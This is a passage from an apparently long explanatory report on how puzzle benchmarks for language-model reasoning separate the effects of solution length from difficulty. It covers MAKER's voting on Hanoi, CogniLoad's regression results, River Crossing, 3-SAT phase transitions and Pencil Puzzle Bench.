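MAKER also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled again. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of these long responses, the model misidentified which disks it could move, found three legal moves where the strategy allowed one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens.

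Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they often came from positions where the model went wrong repeatedly. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The researchers found many more such cases when they allowed long responses and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when they discarded both kinds of response.

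The format check also used some knowledge of the puzzle, because the published code rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. It doesn't check whether the move is legal, so catching bad moves still depends mostly on the vote.

### When voting fails

Voting lowers accuracy if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If each vote has a 45% chance of being right and a 55% chance of being one particular wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of getting the move right to about 35%.

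Such moves limited both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping in *LEAD*. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with one move per call and a three-vote lead.

| Checkers on each side | Moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% |

The model succeeds with 16 checkers a side but fails with 15. A few positions that it consistently gets wrong can explain this, since those positions differ from one size to the next, but the number of moves can't. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move.

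*LEAD* recovered many of the failed Checker Jumping puzzles. When the votes on a single move disagreed, it predicted eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 100% with 15 checkers a side and 80% with 17.

### Why the designs gave different results

The Hanoi experiments all collected the solution in small pieces, but they supplied very different kinds of help.

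| Design | Current position | Strategy | History | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gemini instance | In each prompt | None described | None | None |
| Two Gemini instances | Inferred from the partner's moves | None described | Shared memory | None |
| Claude and DeepSeek in an environment | Returned after every move | None | All earlier moves | Blocking of illegal moves |
| MAKER | In each prompt | A rule for every move | Previous move only | Voting and discarding |

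Voting was essential for solving 20 disks but probably not for getting past eight. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 moves, a model without voting should solve about 78% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and just under 2% of 12-disk puzzles. The strategy and the short history are therefore probably the more important differences at eight disks.

Neither stating a strategy nor collecting the answer in steps looks sufficient alone. The Apple group supplied a Hanoi algorithm in the prompt for a single long response, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The stepwise Gemini runs, which carried little or no history and gave the model no strategy, failed from about eight disks. MAKER combined a stated strategy with stepwise collection, and its rule was simpler than the recursive algorithm in the Apple prompt, which may have mattered.

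*LEAD* is a fairer comparison because it gave every method the same strategy. On Hanoi and Checker Jumping, it compared a single response, a series of responses in which the model chose how many moves to make each time, and one move per call. One move per call generally worked best, except that GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could choose the number of moves. Shortening the context therefore helps, but the best batch size depends on the model and the puzzle.

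In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) explain such differences as a trade-off. A fresh call avoids the errors that come with a long context, but information may be lost when one call hands the task to the next. Dividing the task helps only if it avoids more errors than the lost information causes. In their account, it would not help a model that worked equally well in long and short contexts.

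They tested this on a task in which a model reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Using measurements from single runs and from handoffs, they predicted that dividing the work into five-step pieces would start to help at about 10 transactions. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover is unconfirmed.

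Hanoi is unusually easy to divide. The position and the previous move contain everything the next MAKER call needs, so almost nothing is lost between calls. The two Gemini instances had a worse arrangement because they had to reconstruct the position and also kept a shared history. Most real tasks fall somewhere in between, since a short summary of a half-finished proof or program can easily leave out something important.

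MAKER also spent far more tokens on each move. Its shortest response in the first round of voting was 256 tokens. At that rate, an eight-disk solution in a single response would need about 65,000 tokens, slightly more than the Apple budget. A model could use fewer tokens per move, especially with fewer disks to copy out, but it may not have room in one long response to check every move this carefully.

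One experiment could separate most of these causes. An evaluator would run the same model on eight to ten disks, giving it the position and asking for one move each time. The prompt would have four versions, with or without MAKER's rule and with or without the full history. If the rule alone restored accuracy, the model had probably lacked a way to choose moves. If removing the history restored it, the earlier moves had been interfering. Voting should be off at first, because it would hide small differences in the error rate.

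### What success shows about one model's reasoning

MAKER's run shows that a small model can apply a stated rule to a 20-disk position with very few errors. This is strong evidence that no single move in a large Hanoi puzzle is too hard for language models, so the collapse in single responses must have another cause, such as accumulated errors, a long context or the lack of a usable plan.

The researchers chose the strategy and divided the task into single moves, while the software stored the position, counted the votes and started each new call. The run therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have solved the puzzle by itself. A short program could follow the same strategy without a language model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* presents the run as a test of execution only.

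The researchers do report that models most often suggest this same strategy when the prompt gives none. This is some evidence that models know something about how to solve the puzzle, although they may be recalling the strategy, as with standard Hanoi programs.

Single-move calls also help diagnose failures in longer responses. An evaluator can start a model at many positions along the correct solution, measure its accuracy on each move and multiply the results to get the success rate expected if producing all the moves in one response did no harm. If the predicted rate is 78% for eight disks and the model solves only 20% in one response, most of its failures come from having to produce all the moves together. *LEAD* calls this shortfall the compositionality gap.

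A more demanding test would have the models divide the task themselves. The MAKER researchers tried this on multiplication, using model calls to split a problem into two smaller ones, vote on the split, solve the parts and combine the results. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. The models therefore did part of the planning as well as carrying out the steps. But multiplication has a standard method that any model will have seen in training, so the result is weak evidence about problems whose steps nobody has worked out.

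## Experiments that hold length fixed and vary difficulty

Most scaled puzzles become both longer and harder as N increases, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate after a test. A factorial design also includes short, hard puzzles and long, easy ones. An evaluator can then estimate the effect of difficulty among puzzles of equal length and the effect of length among puzzles of equal difficulty.

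Here are hypothetical scores for three models that fail for different reasons.

| What lowers accuracy | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Difficulty alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Only the combination | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A benchmark with only the first and last kinds of puzzle would give all three models the same scores. In the bottom row, length and difficulty interact, so the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A model might show this pattern if its token budget has room for a long puzzle or a hard one, but not for a puzzle that is both.

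### Which length to hold fixed

Evaluators can directly control the length of the input and the answer. They can give every puzzle the same number of clues, or pad the shorter puzzles with irrelevant text, although ignoring the padding is extra work for the model. They can also request the same kind of answer every time, such as a single word.

These experiments can't fix the length of the reasoning trace, because the model controls how much it writes. An evaluator can cap the trace, force it to end or change the effort setting, but none of these makes a model write exactly 5,000 useful tokens.

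Comparing only the responses that happened to use about 5,000 tokens would hide part of the effect of difficulty. An easy puzzle that took that many tokens was probably one the model found unusually difficult, while a hard puzzle that took so few may be one where the model found the answer by luck or stopped without solving it. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, reports that longer responses were less often correct, as one would expect if harder problems made models write more. Trace length is more useful as a second result reported alongside accuracy than as a way to select responses.

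### How CogniLoad generates its puzzles

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses logic puzzles with separate settings for difficulty, length and distraction. Each puzzle begins with a list of people and their attributes, such as the color of their socks or the music they last listened to. A series of statements then changes those attributes. One statement, for example, has everyone with green socks listen to electronic music. The puzzle ends with a question about one person, such as the color of Brent's socks, and the model has to finish with a one-sentence answer. Another benchmark, *seqBench* (2025), also controls several sources of difficulty separately.

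| Setting | Values tested | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic difficulty (d) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 | Attributes per person, number of people, possible values per attribute, and the most conditions and changes in one statement |
| Length (N) | 20, 50, 100, 250 | Number of statements |
| Relevant share (ρ) | Seven values from 5% to 95% | Share of statements that change the person in the question |

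The generator writes one statement at a time. It first randomly labels the statement as relevant or a distractor, keeping the final share of relevant statements at the planned level. It then picks a reference person, who is the person in the question for a relevant statement and somebody else for a distractor. Next, it picks between 1 and d attributes as conditions and copies in the reference person's current values, so the statement always applies to that person. Finally, it picks between 1 and d attributes to change and gives them new values. It rejects any distractor that would also change the person in the question.

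Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models on all 140 combinations of the settings. Thirteen open models attempted 100 puzzles per combination. The other nine, which included GPT-5, o3 and a later version of DeepSeek-R1, attempted 10 per combination. The prompt and response together could take up to about 32,000 tokens.

### What CogniLoad found

The table gives accuracy at the lowest and highest values of N and d, averaged over the other settings. For the longest puzzles, the last column gives the share of responses that failed because they ran out of tokens.

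| Model | N = 20 | N = 250 | d = 1 | d = 10 | Out of tokens at N = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% | 9% |
| o3 | 99% | 68% | 96% | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97% | 27% | 88% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 70B trained to imitate R1 | 89% | 27% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B trained to imitate R1 | 19% | 14% | 31% | 8% | 27% |

To estimate the effects together, the researchers fitted a regression to each model's results. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

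log-odds = a + b × d + c × log10(N) + e × ρ + f × ρ².

The coefficients for difficulty (b) and length (c) were negative and statistically significant for every model. For GPT-5, b was −0.39 and c was −5.11. Raising the difficulty d from 1 to 10 therefore divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 33, and raising the length N from 20 to 250 divides them by about 270. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that length was the dominant constraint.

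That ranking depends on the ranges tested. If the longest puzzles had contained 100 statements instead of 250, the same coefficient would give a factor of about 36 for GPT-5, close to the factor for difficulty. Over the full ranges, length had the larger effect on 13 of the 22 models and difficulty on the other nine, mostly small models.

For the weakest models, much of the difficulty effect may come from guessing. A random guess is right 33% of the time at d = 1, where each attribute has three possible values, and 9% of the time at d = 10, where each has eleven. Qwen3-1.7B scored 33% and 11% at these two settings, and its scores in between also stayed close to chance. Its accuracy fell by two thirds, but it showed little reasoning ability even on the easiest puzzles.

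### Where the settings overlap

The token limit most affected one of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed 349 of its 1,400 puzzles and ran out of tokens in 317 of those failures. Its accuracy fell from 95% with one attribute to 65% with ten. Over the same range, responses that ran out of tokens rose from 10 to 88 out of 280, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 5 to 9. The regression nevertheless gives Gemini one of the steepest difficulty effects of any model. Varying length and difficulty independently can't separate truncation from bad reasoning if increasing either one pushes responses into the same limit.

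Gemini and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had similar scores on the longest puzzles but failed for different reasons. On puzzles with 250 statements (N = 250), Gemini ran out of tokens on 268 of 350, so it can't have solved more than 23%. DeepSeek solved 27%, ran out of tokens on only 16 puzzles, and gave a wrong answer on 240. A higher token limit might help Gemini a great deal but would do little for DeepSeek. The limit allows about 131 tokens per statement at N = 250, including the statement itself, compared with more than 1,600 at N = 20. Rerunning the longest puzzles under several token limits would show how much of the length effect remains.

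The difficulty setting also changes the length of the input. Each statement has one condition and one change at d = 1 but an average of 5.5 of each at d = 10, and the opening description grows from 2 attribute values to 100. Holding N constant therefore fixes the number of statements but not the number of tokens, and part of the regression's difficulty effect could come from longer prompts.

Some of the extra material adds no necessary work. A statement applies to a person only if that person's own attributes match its conditions, so one person's attributes never affect another's. A solver can therefore ignore everyone except the person in the question, whether there are two people or ten. A model that tracks everybody will have much more to work through in puzzles with more people, but only because its method is inefficient.

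Changing the share of relevant statements comes closest to varying content at a fixed length, because relevant statements and distractors have the same form. Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 97% to 89% and then rose to 91% as the share increased. This is possibly because a model can process statements carelessly and still do well by defaulting to treating them as irrelevant when few are relevant, or as relevant when most are, but neither default works well in between. Raising the share also gives the model more updates to carry out, from 5 to 95 in a puzzle with 100 statements, so this setting doesn't isolate distraction either.

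The regression has no interaction terms, which Kaiser and colleagues leave to future work. The GPT-5 results suggest that such terms matter, because GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 32 puzzles, all of which had 250 statements and at least seven attributes per person.

### River Crossing as a natural experiment

River Crossing allows a similar comparison because boat capacity changes the difficulty separately from the number of pairs. It also shows what can go wrong when an evaluator increases one of these settings without changing the other.

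The original Apple experiments kept a three-seat boat as the number of pairs grew, although the puzzle has no solution with three seats and more than five pairs. A model that recognized a larger puzzle as impossible still scored zero, so the zeros at those sizes provide no evidence about reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues claim that accuracy collapsed on River Crossing. This claim doesn't depend on the items they withdrew, because the models had already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved.

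Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable items. They tested boats with two, three and four seats and groups of 2 to 100 pairs, with ten attempts at each combination. The first three rows of the table give the fewest possible crossings, and the last row gives the number of crossings under the simple repeating routine.

| Pairs | Seats | Crossings | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
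|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | Solved with few tokens |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | Struggled and used many tokens |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | Struggled most, with the highest token use |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | Solved reliably with few tokens |

Answer length can't explain which puzzles were hard for Gemini. Three pairs in a two-seat boat and five pairs in a three-seat boat both take 11 crossings, but one was easy for Gemini and the other very hard. Gemini also solved the 100-pair puzzle, whose answer has about 18 times as many crossings. Its traces were longest on the puzzles with short answers and few solutions, so here a long trace was a sign of searching.

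The 100-pair result mainly shows that Gemini can repeat the routine of sending two of each kind over and one of each back. Once a model has found the routine, it has nothing left to plan, as in the running sums and other tasks that add easy steps. The result is good evidence that this model can write nearly 200 steps, but weaker evidence that it can solve large planning problems.

Gemini solved the puzzle with three pairs, while the models Apple tested failed on what appears to be the same puzzle. The prompts were nearly the same, so the most likely reason is that Gemini was the stronger model, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues didn't rerun the models Apple tested to check. The Apple group's suggestion that models had seen too few examples is a doubtful explanation for failure at three pairs, because the classic riddle has three couples and a two-seat boat. The Apple prompt does, however,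 replace the couples with actors and agents.

With five pairs, the most that a three-seat boat can carry across, a solver has almost no freedom. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, a narrow region between problems with many solutions and problems with none. They mistakenly say that three-seat puzzles with more than five pairs have more solutions, when these are the puzzles they excluded as unsolvable. Difficulty falls beyond five pairs only because they add a seat to the boat.

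An extra seat also shortens the solution. Five pairs need 11 crossings with three seats but only 7 with four, so those two puzzles differ in both length and difficulty. Comparing five pairs in a three-seat boat with seven pairs in a four-seat boat would be better, since both take 11 crossings.

### Logic formulas with a fixed number of variables

The difficulty of 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, can change sharply while the number of variables stays the same. The solver receives a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause names three variables, any of which may be negated, and is satisfied if at least one of the three has the right value. The solver has to find values that satisfy every clause or report that none exist.

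The difficulty of a random formula depends on the number of clauses per variable. A program finishes quickly when there are few clauses, because many assignments work, or when there are many, because the clauses soon contradict each other. The hardest formulas lie near a ratio of 4.27, where a large random formula is as likely to have a solution as not. Conventional programs need far more search there than on either side.

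In random 3-SAT with a fixed number of variables, a satisfying assignment always has the same length. The input grows steadily as the ratio of clauses to variables rises. If accuracy falls near a ratio of 4.27 and then recovers at higher ratios, a longer input can't be the only cause of the drop.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, found this pattern in five models. They turned each formula into a restaurant order, where each dish stood for a variable and each diner's likes and dislikes stood for a clause. Near the critical ratio, accuracy fell to around 10% for models other than DeepSeek-R1. R1 was much more accurate in this hard region than the other models were on easy formulas, and it used more thinking tokens there.

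The experiment doesn't fully fix size, however. The researchers pooled about 5,000 formulas with 1 to 10 variables, so the mix of sizes may have changed along with the ratio. Answer length also varied, because the correct answer to an unsatisfiable formula was two empty lists. Nearly all formulas at high ratios are unsatisfiable, so a model could do well by giving that answer whenever the input was long. Hazra and colleagues suggest that some models do this.

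They partly control for it by looking only at satisfiable formulas. Most models did better when a larger share of possible assignments satisfied the formula, while R1's accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the view that R1 was searching. The other models may have improved because having more solutions made the search easier or because it made a correct guess more likely.

R1's traces also show that a short answer doesn't remove other causes of failure. On puzzles with at most ten values in the answer, R1 often stopped before it had explored every branch of its search. It sometimes overlooked a clause, or treated a variable as settled after backtracking had made it open again. Low accuracy in the hard region therefore doesn't prove that a model lacked a method. The model may have stopped early or made a mistake in execution, and a longer search gives it more chances to make one.

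### When accuracy follows the labels

A larger experiment with a truly fixed number of variables didn't find the dip in most models. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. The number of clauses grows by 57% over this range, from about 263 to 413.

Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, which is usually true at low ratios and almost never at high ones. Their accuracy was therefore high at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero at 5 and above, a drop that could be mistaken for a length effect. Only GPT-5's answers roughly followed the fall in the true share of satisfiable formulas, and they shifted more gradually than that share did.

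The difference from the restaurant puzzles may be due to size. With 75 variables, most models may have been unable to solve even the easier formulas, so their performance could not fall further in the critical region.

Zhang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical formulas to remove the benefit of always giving the same answer. Each pair starts with an unsatisfiable formula, and one small edit, such as negating a variable or deleting a clause, makes it satisfiable. A model gets credit only if it classifies both formulas correctly. A model that calls every formula satisfiable scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on pairs, while random guessing scores 25% on pairs.

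With 25 or more variables, models that don't write a reasoning trace typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right, although their ordinary accuracy was around 50%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50. The 50-variable figure is unreliable because only about a fifth of those runs finished before the time limit.

The two formulas in each pair have almost exactly the same input length, but they don't differ in difficulty. The pairs therefore test whether a model can tell similar formulas apart. The decline from 25 to 50 variables again mixes the effects of size and difficulty.

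A stricter test could use satisfiable formulas that all have the same number of variables and clauses. Even among these, a conventional solver needs many more decisions for some formulas than for others. An evaluator could sort the formulas by the number of decisions and check whether accuracy falls as that number rises. The input and the answer would stay the same length, and only the trace could grow.

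### Adjusting for length afterwards

Evaluators who can't redesign a benchmark can try to control for length statistically, for example by grouping problems of similar length and checking whether difficulty affects accuracy within each group. *Logical Phase Transitions* grouped problems by number of premises, and accuracy within groups still fell as its measure of logical complexity rose. This suggests that complexity mattered apart from the number of premises, but problems in the same group could still differ in other ways.

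Regression extends this approach to several properties at once. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) applied it to four models' scores on questions about long texts. Within each task, it compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each property. Scores were 1.66 points lower for longer texts, 1.60 points lower for deeper reasoning, and 2.14 points lower for questions that needed more evidence. Length therefore mattered about as much as depth over the ranges in those tasks.

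Correlations between length and failure can depend on the choice of problems. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) found that models failed more often on expert-written math problems with longer prompts or longer solutions. The paper calls these links modest and descriptive, not causal. The experts also wrote the problems to defeat models. If they tended to use more text when trying to make a problem hard, length would predict failure even if it didn't cause it.

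### Move count and repetition in pencil puzzles

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) compared solution length with how repetitive the solution is. The benchmark contains 300 puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku and puzzles about shading cells or drawing loops. Each type has five puzzles with short solutions, five with medium ones and five with long ones. In the basic test, a model had to give the complete list of moves in one response.

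He measured repetition with zlib, a standard program that shortens text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. If a 1,000-character move list shrinks to 200 characters, the ratio is 0.2. Waugh's idea is that a model can extend a repetitive solution once it has seen the pattern, while an irregular one requires a new decision at every step. (He describes repetitive solutions as having high ratios, but under his own definition they have low ones.)

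The table shows how much of the variation in solve rates each property accounts for. Most of the figures are adjusted R² values, which include a small penalty for using more predictors.

| Predictor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Number of required moves | 9.2% |
| Type of puzzle | 24.2% |
| Compression ratio | 38.5% |
| Compression ratio and grid area | 41.5% |
| Compression ratio, grid area and type of puzzle | 62.1% |

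Compressibility explained about four times as much of the variation as move count did. Adding puzzle type raised the explained share by about 21 percentage points, nearly as much as type explains alone, so compressibility and type seem to account for mostly different variation. This suggests that compressibility isn't just a stand-in for type, even though each type has its own style of solution and some use a longer notation for moves.

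The result still doesn't show that length is unimportant. The weak correlation with move count is calculated across all 20 types, and a 50-move puzzle of one type may be much harder than a 100-move puzzle of another. More moves could therefore reduce accuracy within every type even if the overall correlation is weak. Waugh selected short, medium and long puzzles within each type, so each type could be analyzed separately, but 15 puzzles per type are too few for a precise estimate.

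Compressibility also depends on length. Short texts usually compress poorly because the compressor has little earlier text to refer back to. Every move also begins with similar text, which compresses better as the list of moves grows. A longer solution can therefore have a lower ratio even if its decisions are no more repetitive.

Because 49% of the puzzles were not solved by any model, the regression can't distinguish puzzles that are slightly too hard from those that are far too hard. Each result also comes from a single run. At GPT-5.2's highest effort setting, 35% of requests failed after one to four hours without returning an answer, which Waugh attributes to a server time limit. If models take longer on puzzles with irregular solutions, that limit could account for some of those puzzles' apparent difficulty.

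An evaluator could test the idea more directly by generating puzzles of one type on grids of one size, then pairing puzzles whose solutions have the same number of moves but where only one solution is repetitive. Neither the type of puzzle nor the number of moves could explain a consistent difference in accuracy within the pairs.
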